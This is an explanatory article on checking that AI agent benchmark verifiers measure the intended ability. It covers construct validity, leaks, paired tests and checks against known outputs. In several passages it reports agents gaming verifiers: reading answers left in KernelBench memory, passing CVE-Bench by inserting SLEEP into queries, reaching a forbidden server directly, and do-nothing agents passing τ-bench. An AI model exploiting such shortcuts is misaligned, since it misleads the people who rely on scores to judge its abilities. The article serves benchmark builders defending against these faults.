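# Checking that benchmark verifiers test what they are meant to test

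## What a benchmark verifier is and how it can measure the wrong thing

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a command line and using the results to choose its next action. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks and a method of scoring the agent's work on them. In SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, agents try to fix bugs reported in Python projects. In WebArena, they carry out jobs on replica websites. AI companies publish the scores when they release a model, and readers take them as evidence of what the model can do.

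A benchmark's scores come from its verifier, which judges an agent's attempts. The verifier can be a program, a language model grading against written criteria, or both. An agent might submit a code change, an edited database or a page of prose, and usually more than one version would be correct. The verifier has to accept every correct version and reject anything incorrect. Even then, the score can be misleading, because an agent sometimes reaches the right result without using the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

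### The parts of a task

*SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of how much packaged know-how helps agents, requires every task to have four components. The instruction describes the objective and the expected output. The environment is the sealed-off computer system where the agent works, which already contains the task's data files. The reference solution is the task author's solution (called an "oracle" in SkillsBench and a "gold" solution elsewhere), and it must pass the verifier before the task can enter the benchmark. The verifier in SkillsBench is a set of test scripts. Many benchmarks also give the agent tools, which are functions it can call to read files, run code or change records.

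An attempt leaves behind a trajectory, the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and observations, and it leaves the environment in some final state. The two can disagree. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a practical guide to building such tests, gives the case of a flight-booking agent whose last message announces a successful booking. What matters is whether the database holds a reservation. (Anthropic's words for the trajectory and the verifier are "transcript" and "grader".)

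An invented task shows how the parts fit together. A courier company keeps a delivery log and a complaint log, and the agent is asked to count the complaints customers made before their parcel arrived. The environment contains both files, and the agent has one tool for reading files and one for running Python. The delivery log uses Universal Time and the complaint log uses New York winter time, which is five hours behind. Only a header line in the complaint file indicates the difference. A complaint stamped 11:30 therefore looks earlier than a delivery stamped 15:00, although the customer complained an hour and a half after the parcel came. Seven late complaints look early for this reason, so an agent that compares the raw timestamps gets 19 instead of the correct 12. The reference solution reads the header, shifts the times and prints 12, and the simplest possible verifier compares the agent's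 final number with 12.

The task's builder wants to know whether agents check that two sources of data are compatible before combining them. The answer, 12, matters only as evidence of this, and it is evidence only because an agent has to notice that the clocks differ to reach it. What the agent has to notice is the task's intended insight.

### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifiers check the agent's output. If the output is a short answer, a program can check whether it matches the correct answer exactly or contains it. If the output is code, the verifier runs it. SWE-bench Verified passes a fix if the tests that used to fail now pass and the fix doesn't break any that passed before.

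When a task requires an agent to change something, a verifier can inspect the final state. For a shopping task, WebArena checks the site's records for the order, because a confirmation page alone is weak evidence that the order was placed. OSWorld, a benchmark of general computer use, runs scripts that examine files, application settings and databases after the agent stops. A state check needs a list of every end state that counts as success, and it should also check that the agent didn't change things it should have left alone.

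Process checks examine the agent's trajectory, including which tools it called, in what order, and in how many turns. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a customer-refund task whose verifier requires an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation message, all within ten turns. Some of these requirements are part of the task, since paying an unidentified caller is a failure even if the caller turns out to be genuine. Others may only reflect the approach the builder had in mind. Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. The UIUC Kang Lab's *agentic benchmarks* site, however, recommends process measures alongside outcome measures. A builder can follow both pieces of advice by checking only the steps that the instruction requires.

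A model judge is a language model that grades an attempt against a rubric, a written list of what a good attempt contains. It can handle free text and answers nobody anticipated, which string comparison can't. But its verdicts can vary between runs, and Anthropic advises calibrating them against human experts.

Real verifiers often mix these kinds. Some add up weighted scores and set a threshold, and others require every check to pass. If every check must pass, a single faulty one is enough to fail correct work, however good the others are.

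### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same difficulty when they tried to measure anxiety or intelligence, which nobody can observe directly and for which no agreed external measure exists. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such an attribute a "construct", meaning something the tester postulates about people and assumes is reflected in their test performance.

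Cronbach and Meehl's worked example concerns a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support using X to predict sweating. A claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might equally measure academic ambition. The tester has to find evidence on which the two interpretations differ. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with how far painful electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and it has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims. These results make ambition a poor explanation. Cronbach and Meehl say the tester's problem is to answer the question "What constructs account for variance in test performance?" The builder of an agent benchmark has the same problem, and has to show that differences in agents'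 scores come from the ability named in the benchmark's description.

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways a test can fail to measure its construct, which is the ability or quality it is meant to measure. Construct under-representation means that the test is too narrow. For example, a benchmark of "care with data" made up entirely of time-zone puzzles would miss duplicate records and mismatched currencies. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores. This can be irrelevant difficulty, as when pupils who know the history fail a history test because they read poorly, or irrelevant easiness, as when clues in the wording let people answer correctly without the knowledge. Messick thought both threats were present in all assessments, so the practical aim is to find out how large they are.

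Messick also held that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and not to the test. If a builder adds a hint about time zones to the delivery-log task, a score of 12 still shows that an agent can convert times correctly, but no longer shows that the agent would have noticed the problem. A builder who has never written down what the score is meant to show can't tell whether it is still decent evidence for that claim. Even a written claim leaves room for argument about what belongs in the test. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge and a legitimate part of a test of "mathematical power".

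Researchers often skip this step with language models. Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that they tend to report a benchmark result as though it were the capability itself, while users mostly want to know whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on any particular mathematics benchmark.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started from 46,114 papers at six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and 29 experts coded the 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Of these, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, though the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. For verification, 81.3% relied at least partly on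 exact matching and 17.1% on a model judge.

These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also covers language-model benchmarks of every kind, but it includes only conference papers, so it omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Fixing either problem seems unlikely to make the overall picture much better. Bean and colleagues draw eight recommendations from the review, and the one closest to verifier design is to measure the intended phenomenon and nothing else. They point out that 21.1% of the benchmarks require a structured output format such as JSON, which can cause a model that knows the answer to fail.

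### Task validity, outcome validity and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist

For agents in particular, the most systematic treatment comes from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They studied 17 agent benchmarks in wide use between January 2024 and March 2025, along with published reports of their faults, and reduced the requirements to two conditions. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity holds when the verdict is positive if and only if the agent did the task. Together they form a chain:

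target ability ⇔ task done ⇔ positive verdict

Each link can break in either direction, and Zhu and colleagues give real cases of all four breaks:

- **The agent has the ability but cannot do the task.** Rate limits on WebArena's sites stopped agents partway through.
- **The agent does the task without the ability.** KernelBench, which asks for fast graphics-processor code, left the right answers in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them.
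- **The verdict is positive although the task is not done.** CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. One of its attacks works by making a database pause, and the verifier merely looked for the command SLEEP in the database log. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, which inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points.
- **The task is done but the verdict is negative.** Websites used in OSWorld changed their layout, the verifier's scripts went on looking for the old page elements, and 13 of the 46 problems in the Chrome section broke. The measured success rate of one leading agent came out 28 points too low.

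Task validity, taken literally, is unachievable. Counting complaints also requires the ability to read English and write a loop, and an agent with every relevant ability can still make a mistake. The condition is more useful as an ideal to work toward. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adopts a weaker version called protocol validity, under which a score counts as evidence of an ability only if the whole set-up, including files, tools, feedback and scoring, leaves no way to succeed without that ability. This version covers shortcuts but doesn't cover correct work that fails.

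The Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns the two conditions into items a builder can check. It has 43 items, according to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post from the same team, and they fall into three parts. The task-validity items include checking that the environment is clean at the start of each task, that the agent cannot reach the answers, and that an automatic solver can complete the task. The outcome-validity items depend on the kind of verifier. A string match should handle equivalent wordings, a test suite should come with evidence of its quality, and a model judge should come with evidence of its accuracy and its agreement with people. Under the reporting items, builders should publish known weaknesses, statistical significance and the scores of trivial agents.

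Zhu and colleagues applied the list to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in reporting. Benchmarks change, so these results apply to the versions from early 2025.

The checklist is good at prompting the right questions, but its scores are a poor way to rank benchmarks. Each satisfied item earns one point, though a single failed item can matter more than ten satisfied ones. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 100% for task validity on the Kang Lab's site, 50% for outcome validity and 30.8% for reporting. The boundary between task validity and outcome validity is also not always clear. The team's own example of broken task validity is τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark where a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks. Yet their item-by-item assessment gives τ-bench full marks for task validity and records the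 fault under outcome validity.

### False passes, false failures and the two rates

A false pass is a wrong attempt that the verifier accepts, and a false failure is a correct attempt that it rejects. To measure how often each happens, a builder runs the verifier on attempts whose correctness is known. The acceptance rate (the true positive rate in statistics) is the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts, and the rejection rate (the true negative rate) is the share of wrong attempts that it rejects.

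Neither the acceptance rate nor the rejection rate means much alone, because a verifier that rejects everything has a perfect rejection rate and an acceptance rate of zero. Accuracy can hide this failure too. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,566 correct and 3,427 wrong attempts at 222 agent tasks, and a verifier that rejected all of them would agree with the labels 69% of the time. The paper therefore adds the two rates, in percent, and subtracts 100, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores zero and a perfect one scores 100.

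The collection tests verifiers written by language models, which were much better at rejecting wrong work than at accepting correct work. Across 19 models, acceptance rates ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%, and rejection rates from 79.2% to 96.3%. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports the same pattern in test suites written by language models, which accepted between 4% and 44% of correct programs and rejected at least 94% of wrong ones. Verifiers written by people may well do better, but these results are still a reason to distrust any verifier that has only been shown to catch bad work.

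### Four faults in the delivery-log task

Four faults account for much of what keeps an agent's attempt from receiving a meaningful score. Researchers have no standard taxonomy for them, so the names used here are descriptive, and individual studies use other terms.

**Prompt leakage** means that the task text gives away the answer or the intended insight. Suppose the delivery-log instruction ends with the words "mind the time zones". An agent that would have compared raw timestamps now looks for time zones, finds the header and answers 12. In a real case that *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) calls "task-prompt leaks", the program running the experiment copied each task's success criteria word for word into the prompt.

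**Visible tool leakage** has the same effect, but the leak is in the names, descriptions or outputs of the agent's tools. If the delivery-log agent finds a tool called convert_timezone next to its file reader, it learns that the puzzle is about time zones before opening a file. The same tool in a list of sixty general utilities would reveal much less, so this fault is a matter of degree. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) classifies both kinds of leak as "answer leakage", and its automatic checker searches prompts, tool descriptions and error messages for the reference answer. A search for "12" would miss the leak in either version of the delivery-log task, because the leak reveals the insight needed to solve the task rather than the answer itself.

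**False process failure** means that the verifier fails correct work because the agent took steps the checker did not expect. Suppose the delivery-log verifier requires a call to convert_timezone as proof that the agent accounted for the time zones. An agent that reads the header and adds five hours in its own Python code reports the correct answer, 12, but fails. The requirement also forces the builder to keep the leaking tool visible to the agent. Yin and colleagues found a similar failure in a banking task, where a model-written verifier's list of permitted tools omitted a harmless look-up that the task allowed. The verifier rejected all nine correct attempts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) uses "evaluator false negative" for the wider category of correct work that the verifier fails, and distinguishes it from genuine agent failures and broken tasks.

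**Judge-rubric mismatch** means that a model judge's verdict does not follow the rubric, or that the rubric does not describe the intended insight. For example, a judge might pass any delivery-log answer that mentions time zones. An agent could then pass by noting that the logs may use different time zones, even if it converts nothing and reports the wrong count of 19. This false pass looks the same whether the judge or the rubric caused it, but the fix depends on what the rubric required. The judge needs fixing if the rubric required the correct count, while the rubric itself needs fixing if it required only "awareness of time zones".

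To see how the two rates respond, suppose the builder has ten correct attempts and ten wrong ones (the figures are invented). All ten correct attempts mention time zones, but only four of them used convert_timezone. Three of the wrong attempts also mention time zones.

| Version of the task | Acceptance rate | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier compares the number with 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Verifier also requires a convert_timezone call | 40% | 100% |
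| Judge credits any mention of time zones | 100% | 70% |
| Verifier compares the number with 12, hint in the prompt | 100% | 100% |

The acceptance and rejection rates immediately reveal the process check and the lenient judge, but not the leak. With the hint in place, the share of agents that answer 12 might climb from half to nine in ten, and the verifier would be right to accept all of them, because 12 is the correct count. The rates measure only how well the verdict reflects whether the agent did the task. A leak lets agents do the task without the ability being tested, so a builder has to look for leaks separately, in the material the agent sees.

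## Stating what a task tests and checking that it decides the result

Before looking for a leaked insight, a builder has to write down what the insight is. One sentence per task is enough if it states what the agent must notice, what evidence would show that the agent noticed it, and which shortcuts would not count. The builder can then check the sentence by running an agent with and without the insight to see whether the verdict changes.

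### Writing the claim

A vague claim for the delivery-log task would be "This task tests careful data analysis." Suppose an agent checks both files for duplicates and missing values, compares the raw timestamps and reports 19. It was careful in several ways, and nothing in the claim settles whether it should pass. A checkable claim would be:

> The agent must notice that the two logs use different clocks. It shows this by converting all the times to one clock and reporting 12. It does not count if the agent gets 12 by luck, converts the times because the task text or a tool's name prompted it to, or mentions time zones without converting the times.

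Someone who disagrees with this can point to the specific part. The builder can also use each part to check the task, by searching the prompt and the tools for the insight, making sure the verifier detects the evidence, and testing the verifier on wrong attempts that use the shortcuts. For example, a verifier that only compares the final number with 12 can't rule out a lucky guess, so the builder has to decide whether lucky guesses are rare enough to ignore.

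Educational testers have worked this way for decades. *Implications of Evidence-Centered Design for Educational Testing* (Mislevy and Haertel, 2006) treats an assessment as an argument from what students do in a few situations to what they can do in general. The argument consists of a claim about the student, data from the task and the student's performance, and a warrant, which is the reason the data support the claim. Designers also list the other skills a task requires, to anticipate what Messick called irrelevant difficulty. In the delivery-log task, for example, an agent might notice the clocks but then subtract five hours instead of adding them.

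*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to language-model benchmarks. Benchmark builders use its 20-question worksheet to describe each design choice, justify it, and support the justification with evidence. Liu and colleagues filled it in for the well-known benchmarks BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, and found that all three generally lacked justification and validation.

Some recent agent benchmarks apply a similar check to individual tasks. *JarvisBench* (2026) covers tasks that need a decision from the user partway through. Its builders searched 2,038 candidate tasks and kept only those where they could attribute failure to the missing human judgment. They excluded tasks that depended on missing tools, unstable services or the grader's particular wording.

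*EurekaBench* (2026) tests scientific discovery. In one set of instructions, its model judge may credit an insight only by quoting both the agent's statement of it and the measurement that tested it. This rule suits an experiment with a written record. In the delivery-log task, however, it would fail an agent that converted the times correctly without comment, so the evidence in a claim should be something that every correct approach produces.

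### The paired test

A well-written claim can still be false. The paired test checks it by running the same agent on the task repeatedly, with the insight supplied in some runs and withheld in the others:

difference = pass rate with the insight − pass rate without it

Nothing else should change. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, pairs tasks that differ in exactly one respect, so this change can explain any difference in behaviour.

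For the delivery-log task, the builder supplies the insight by adding a sentence to the instruction: "The complaint log uses New York time, five hours behind the delivery log." The added sentence must not include the count, or an agent could pass without doing any work. The version without the sentence should match the benchmark task exactly, including its tools and files. Three invented sets of results, from 20 runs in each condition, show what the builder might find.

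| Passes with the insight | Passes without it | Difference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 75 points | Healthy: the insight decides the result |
| 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 15 points | A leak, or an agent that notices unaided |
| 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 15 points | False failures, or a task that agents cannot solve |

The two doubtful results have the same difference, so a builder has to look at both pass rates as well.

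A result of 18 against 15 usually raises suspicion of a leak, but the agent may simply have read the header and understood it, which is the ability the task tests. Removing evidence helps show which happened. *Recall or Recheck?* (2026), which tests phone agents with memory, checks each task with all its designated evidence, with none of it, and with selected pieces removed. If an agent still answers 12 after the builder deletes the header line, it is probably getting the five-hour difference some other way. Deleting the header would not expose a leak through the convert_timezone tool, because an agent prompted by the tool still has to read the header. To check for that leak, the builder has to keep the header, hide the tool and see whether the number of passes drops below 15.

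A result of 6 against 3 means that something other than the insight is stopping the agent. The builder should read the 14 failures in which the agent had the insight. If the agent reported 12 in many of them, the verifier is rejecting correct work. If it never reported 12, a file may be missing, or the rest of the task may be too hard. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 command-line tasks that every agent had failed. It found that 78 were credible unsolved tasks and the other 47 needed repair, exclusion or more evidence.

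Even a large difference may arise only because any extra hint makes an agent more careful. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, control for this with a third condition. Their agents answer questions with no added source, with a source containing the correct answer, or with a matching source containing a wrong one. In the main experiment, the correct source beat the wrong one by 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points across three models. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the correct answer helping and how much from the wrong one hurting. For the delivery-log task, a harmless control would be an equally long note about duplicate records. If that note raised the pass rate as much as the time-zone sentence did, the claim about what the task tests would be doubtful.

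### The discrimination index

Exam designers use a similar measure from classical test theory, the item discrimination index. It is the share of high scorers who answer a question correctly minus the share of low scorers who do. According to Tristan's *The Item Discrimination Index*, testers usually compare the top and bottom 27% by total score. If 90% of the top group and 15% of the bottom group answer correctly, the index is 0.75. The University of Florida's *Module 4c Difficulty and Discrimination* (2019) recommends a minimum of 0.20. A negative index means that high scorers do worse than low scorers, which *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* attributes to poor question design.

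The index compares different people, sorted by their scores on the test itself. If every task in a benchmark had the same leak, the agents that exploited it would score highest overall, and each leaky task would seem to discriminate well. The paired test avoids this problem by keeping the agent fixed and changing what the agent knows.

A more similar measure is the pretest-posttest index, which compares performance on the same question before and after teaching. van der Linden (1981), in *A latent trait look at pretest-posttest validation of criterion-referenced test items*, traces it to Cox and Vargas in 1966. *Assessing Instructional Sensitivity Using the Pre-Post Difference Index* (2018) uses an invented class of 120 people as an example, and three of its questions resemble the three delivery-log results. The share of correct answers rises from 0.16 to 0.86 on a good question, but only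 from 0.83 to 0.88 on one most people could already answer, and from 0.30 to 0.32 on one where either the question or the teaching was poor. The article's threshold for an acceptable rise is 0.2, which seems low for the paired test, since telling an agent the insight should help much more than a course of lessons.

### Lenient judges, noise and the choice of agent

The paired test can miss a judge that rewards the wrong thing. The lenient judge, for example, passes any answer that mentions time zones. With the extra sentence in the instruction, 18 of 20 answers mention them, but only 11 report the correct count. Without that sentence, 3 of 20 mention them. The judge therefore passes 18 answers against 3, the same result as for a healthy task, although seven of the 18 are wrong. The paired test shows that the verdict depends on the insight, but a builder still has to check whether the passing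 answers are correct.

A pass also doesn't prove that the agent used the insight it was given. In *AgentSpy* (2026), assessors reviewed agents' behaviour on 88 tasks that came with written guidance, and judged that in 15 of them the agent reached the result without using the guidance.

Twenty runs per condition are enough to confirm that an insight has a large effect, but not to tell a smaller effect from none. If 18 runs pass in one condition and 3 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference (calculated from the Wilson intervals for the two pass rates) is about 46 to 87 percentage points. If 18 and 15 pass, it is −9 to 38 points, so the insight might have a substantial effect or none. A builder needs about 100 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 90% to 75%. It makes sense to start with 20 runs per condition and add more for tasks with unclear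 results.

The result also depends on the agent. An agent that can't do arithmetic with times will fail even with the insight, and one that always reads file headers will pass without it. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compared an agent's work on 49 tasks with and without packaged guidance. The average pass rate rose by only 0.34 points with the guidance, although the two sets of trajectories differed in 696 places. On 37 of the tasks, the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests without guidance, which left little room for improvement. Each task was run only once per condition, so the per-task changes are very noisy.

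Exam statistics have the same limitation. *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory* (Hambleton and Jones, 1993) notes that these statistics are most useful when the people in the trial resemble those who will take the exam. A builder should therefore run the trial with agents similar to those the benchmark will rank, and repeat it when much stronger agents appear.

### An audit of 100 hidden preferences

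In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used a small version of the paired test to build a benchmark, ATRBench, and then checked the results by hand. ATRBench tests whether an assistant asks about a lasting preference that a later task will require. For example, a user might dislike crowded events but never mention it. The user is offline during the later task, and an agent that does not know the preference is likely to choose the wrong action.

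While building the benchmark, Wu and colleagues ran each later task three times with the preference supplied and three times without it. They kept a task if the agent took the expected action in at least two of the runs with the preference and at most one of the runs without it. They kept 284 of 340 candidates, some after revision. Three runs make a coarse filter, because a task still has a 50% chance of passing the no-preference condition even if an agent without the preference would choose the expected action half the time.

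One author then audited a random 100 of the 284 preferences without seeing the filter's verdicts. In 3 cases, an agent that did not know the preference would still reach the expected action. In 8, the preference did not settle which action was correct. In 19, the earlier sessions revealed the preference through behaviour, because they included at least two choices consistent with it. The author found no case where those sessions stated or strongly implied the preference in words, and none where the programmed check misrepresented the preference.

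The filter could not catch the 19 behavioural leaks because it ran the later task without the earlier sessions. The withheld condition therefore needs to include everything the agent will see in the real benchmark.

Agents passed 82.5% to 96.7% of the later tasks when told the preference, and 15.0% to 23.7% when left to ask for it. Wu and colleagues argue that the faults they found make this gap look smaller, since leaks help the uninformed agent and ambiguous rules hurt the informed one. That is reasonable for the average gap, but comparisons between agents are less safe, because an agent that infers preferences well from past choices could score well without asking. The audit also had only one auditor, so agreement can't be measured, and 19 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 28%.

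### Knowledge-gated tasks

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, build the paired test into each task. The task comes with a short document of specialist knowledge, often private conventions such as a company's 12% overhead rate, which no agent could work out from the instruction. The instruction is the same with and without the document. It refers only to "the established in-house specification" and tells the agent to use common conventions if it can't find one, so that an agent without the document still submits an answer.

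Across fifteen tasks with five runs per condition, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 51 of 75 runs with the document and none of 75 without it. On one costing task, Tian and colleagues also changed three of the document's conventions to plausible wrong values. The agent failed all five runs with this version, after passing all five with the correct document.

They kept a task if Opus passed at least 60% of runs with the document and none without it. A second agent, Qwen3.6-Plus in different agent software, also had to pass no more than 40% of runs with the document. Seven tasks qualified. The limit on Qwen is a difficulty requirement and doesn't test whether a task depends on the document, since a task that Qwen solves easily can still depend on it. Three of the rejected tasks had no passes in any condition, the same pattern as 6 against 3 in the delivery-log example.

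Fifteen tasks and five runs per condition are too few for firm conclusions about any one task. One different outcome changes a task's pass rate by 20 percentage points, and even five passes out of five are consistent with a true pass rate as low as 57%. Automated searches for leaks covered only nine of the fifteen tasks.

A follow-up experiment showed how much the choice of agent matters. Qwen had failed all five runs on each of two tasks despite having the document. When the researchers put the document and the data into an ordinary conversation, with no tools or files, Qwen recited every convention they asked about and solved the task in all 20 trials. Its earlier failures probably came from trouble with tools, files or output formats. Someone who saw only the pass rates might have thought it could not apply the conventions.

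Knowledge-gated tasks also support a different claim from the delivery-log task. In the delivery-log task, an agent can find the header without the time-zone hint, and the benchmark measures whether it does. In a knowledge-gated task, an agent can't discover the conventions without the private document, so the version with the document has to be the real test. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that success then shows an agent can apply rules it has received, which is only part of professional competence.

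## Checking task files and proving that a task can be solved

The paired test takes about 40 agent runs per task, and one misspelled file name can waste all of them, so quicker checks come first. Static checks read the task's files without running an agent. Solvability checks run the task with outputs whose correct verdict the builder already knows, such as the reference solution or an empty folder. They confirm that an agent could complete the task and that the verifier would detect its success.

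### Static checks

AFTER, a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks that Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, stores each task as a folder with a metadata file, an instruction, input files and a test script. The delivery-log task could use the same layout, with a metadata file like this one:

```yaml
id: delivery-log-01
agent_sees:
  instruction: instruction.md
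  files: [inputs/deliveries.csv, inputs/complaints.csv]
  tools: [read_file, run_python]
checker_only:
  insight: "The two logs use different clocks."
  expected_answer: 12
  reference_solution: solution/solve.py
  verifier: tests/check_answer.py
```

A schema is a set of rules for a task file. Here it might require every field to be present, the expected answer to be a whole number, and everything under "checker_only" to stay hidden from the agent. A short program can then run the static checks in order.

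The schema first checks required fields and types. If the builder enters the expected answer as "12", in quotation marks, the schema catches the mistake immediately. Without this check, a verifier that compares the values directly would fail every agent that counted correctly, because Python treats the text "12" and the number 12 as different.

The next step is to check that every listed file exists, every tool name matches a tool in the environment, and no two tasks share an id. Storing a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) for each input file also lets you detect later edits to the data.

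The instruction, data, reference solution and verifier must also agree. A program can check part of this, such as whether the verifier opens the output file named in the instruction. Zhu and colleagues found verifiers that assume a format the task doesn't state, such as an answer beginning with "Answer:", and recommend stating any such rule in the task. A person or a language model has to read the files side by side to judge whether the verifier rewards the task described in the instruction, because that depends on what the files mean.

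Finally, no checker-only field may reach the agent. The builder assembles the exact prompt and folder that the agent will receive and searches them for the field names, the hidden file paths and the text of the insight. Searching for "12" would be useless because the number probably occurs many times in the two logs' timestamps. The program in *Self-Reflective APIs* that copied success criteria into the prompt would have failed this check.

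Static checks can't catch an answer that is well formed but wrong. Suppose the builder overlooks the header while writing solve.py, gets 19, and copies 19 into the metadata file. Nineteen is a whole number, every path is valid, and the reference solution passes the verifier. The mistake will probably go unnoticed until a second person works out the answer independently.

### Generating the files from one source

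When people write the instruction, environment, reference solution and verifier separately, the four can end up describing slightly different tasks. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) calls this "artifact drift" and generates all four from one source to prevent it. A domain expert describes a business process, and an engineer turns the description into a constraint program, which lists the decisions to make, the rules they must satisfy and the quantity to optimise. For each sampled set of prices, deadlines and stock levels, a solver either finds a provably optimal plan or rejects the sample. Four generators then produce the task's files from the solved program.

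ERP-Bench is a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in the business software Odoo. The tasks are based on 29 workflow patterns, which were developed through about 40 hours of interviews and reviews with practitioners. The pipeline generated all 300 tasks from these patterns in about 11 minutes. It rejected 732 samples as infeasible, but the solver ran out of time on 457 of them, so some of those may have had a solution.

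Knowing the optimum gives the builder an unusual extra check. If an agent's plan satisfies every rule and beats the optimum, either the constraint program or the verifier is wrong. That never happened in 16,159 attempts.

A single source makes repairs easy, because one correction fixes every task generated from it, but a mistake in the source also affects all of those tasks. If the constraint program for the delivery-log task left out the clock difference, the instruction, solution and verifier would all be consistent with the same wrong answer, 19. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge this limit and also note that their instructions are more explicit than many real requests. A builder using the method for the delivery-log task would have to make sure that the generator put the time zone in the data file and not in the instruction.

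### Outputs with known verdicts

The reference solution should pass in a fresh copy of the environment, with nothing left over from earlier runs. A pass shows that the environment works and that the verifier accepts at least one output. A verifier that accepts every output would also accept the reference solution, so the builder also needs to test outputs that should fail.

The easiest of these uses a do-nothing agent, which stops at once without touching the environment. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse. A refusal leaves the database unchanged, so the verifier counts an unchanged database as success, and the do-nothing agent passes these tasks. Zhu and colleagues point out that it therefore outscored an agent built on GPT-4o on the airline tasks, 38% to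 35%.

The final database is correct in these cases, but the verifier doesn't check whether the agent looked up the ticket rules and told the customer that the change was impossible. The builder therefore has to check the agent's reply as well. The reply check can have the same weakness. In WebArena, the model judge accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A".

Rana and Ivanov ran both checks on all 300 ERP-Bench tasks. On every task, the reference solution got full marks and the do-nothing agent got zero.

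*EVOCOWORK* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored three outputs for each of 240 office tasks: the reference output, an empty folder, and a corrupt package in which every file had the right name but meaningless contents. The reference should score exactly 1 and the other two exactly 0. All 720 checks ran with networking switched off.

| Type of task (60 each) | Reference scores 1 | Empty folder scores 0 | Corrupt files score 0 |
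|---|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Documents | 60 | 53 | 53 |
| Spreadsheets | 60 | 27 | 26 |
| Several file types | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Testing only the reference solutions would not have revealed these faults. Seven document tasks gave bad output some credit, usually 0.10 for leaving the input files unchanged. Fifteen spreadsheet tasks gave an empty folder between 0.05 and 0.20, and 16 gave corrupt files credit in the same range. Another 18 spreadsheet tasks scored below zero because of penalties, which is untidy but gives no undeserved credit. The credit for unchanged inputs is a small version of the τ-bench fault, since an agent can earn it by doing nothing. One fix would be to award it only when the agent also delivers a valid file.

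These checks are weak evidence of how well a verifier grades real work. When Liu and colleagues had people grade 60 agent outputs of each type, the spreadsheet verifiers came closest to the human scores, with an average gap of 3.8 points out of 100. The presentation verifiers were furthest away, at 9.6 points, despite their perfect record on known outputs. Plausible wrong work is a harder test than an empty folder, and builders can produce it by mutation testing, which introduces small deliberate errors into correct solutions.

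AFTER tests the verifier on an empty output, a constant output and a random output, and the verifier must reject all three. This automatic filter was especially useful because a language model drafted 288 of the 382 tasks. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed every task, each spending about 32 hours, or five minutes per task.

A constant output exposes a verifier that checks only the format. A random output exposes an answer that is too easy to guess, but one try may not be enough. In the delivery-log task, an agent that guesses a whole number from 0 to 40 has a 1 in 41 chance of giving the correct answer, 12. A single guess would nearly always fail, but a batch of 20 would include at least one 12 about 39% of the time. The builder could make guessing much harder by also asking for the order numbers of the 12 complaints.

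Repeated runs should give the same verdict. For example, solve.py might convert New York times with the computer's current UTC offset instead of the winter one. It would print 12 in January, but in July New York is four hours behind UTC, so the count may change. Ten runs on the same afternoon would give the same verdict, so some runs should use a different date or machine. AFTER also requires verdicts to stay consistent when the builder regenerates the input data.

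Suspiciously uniform results from trial agents are also worth investigating. While revising CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently succeeded at one kind of attack, in which they had to make a website contact a forbidden server. The agents could contact the server directly because it was on the same network. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers blocked this access.

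### Solving the task from the visible material alone

A passing reference solution doesn't prove that an agent could solve the task, because the solution's author may have known something the agent can't find out. Suppose solve.py adds five hours to every complaint time, and a faulty export script has removed the header from the complaint log. The reference solution never reads the header, so it still prints 12 and passes, but without the header an agent has no way to learn that the clocks differ.

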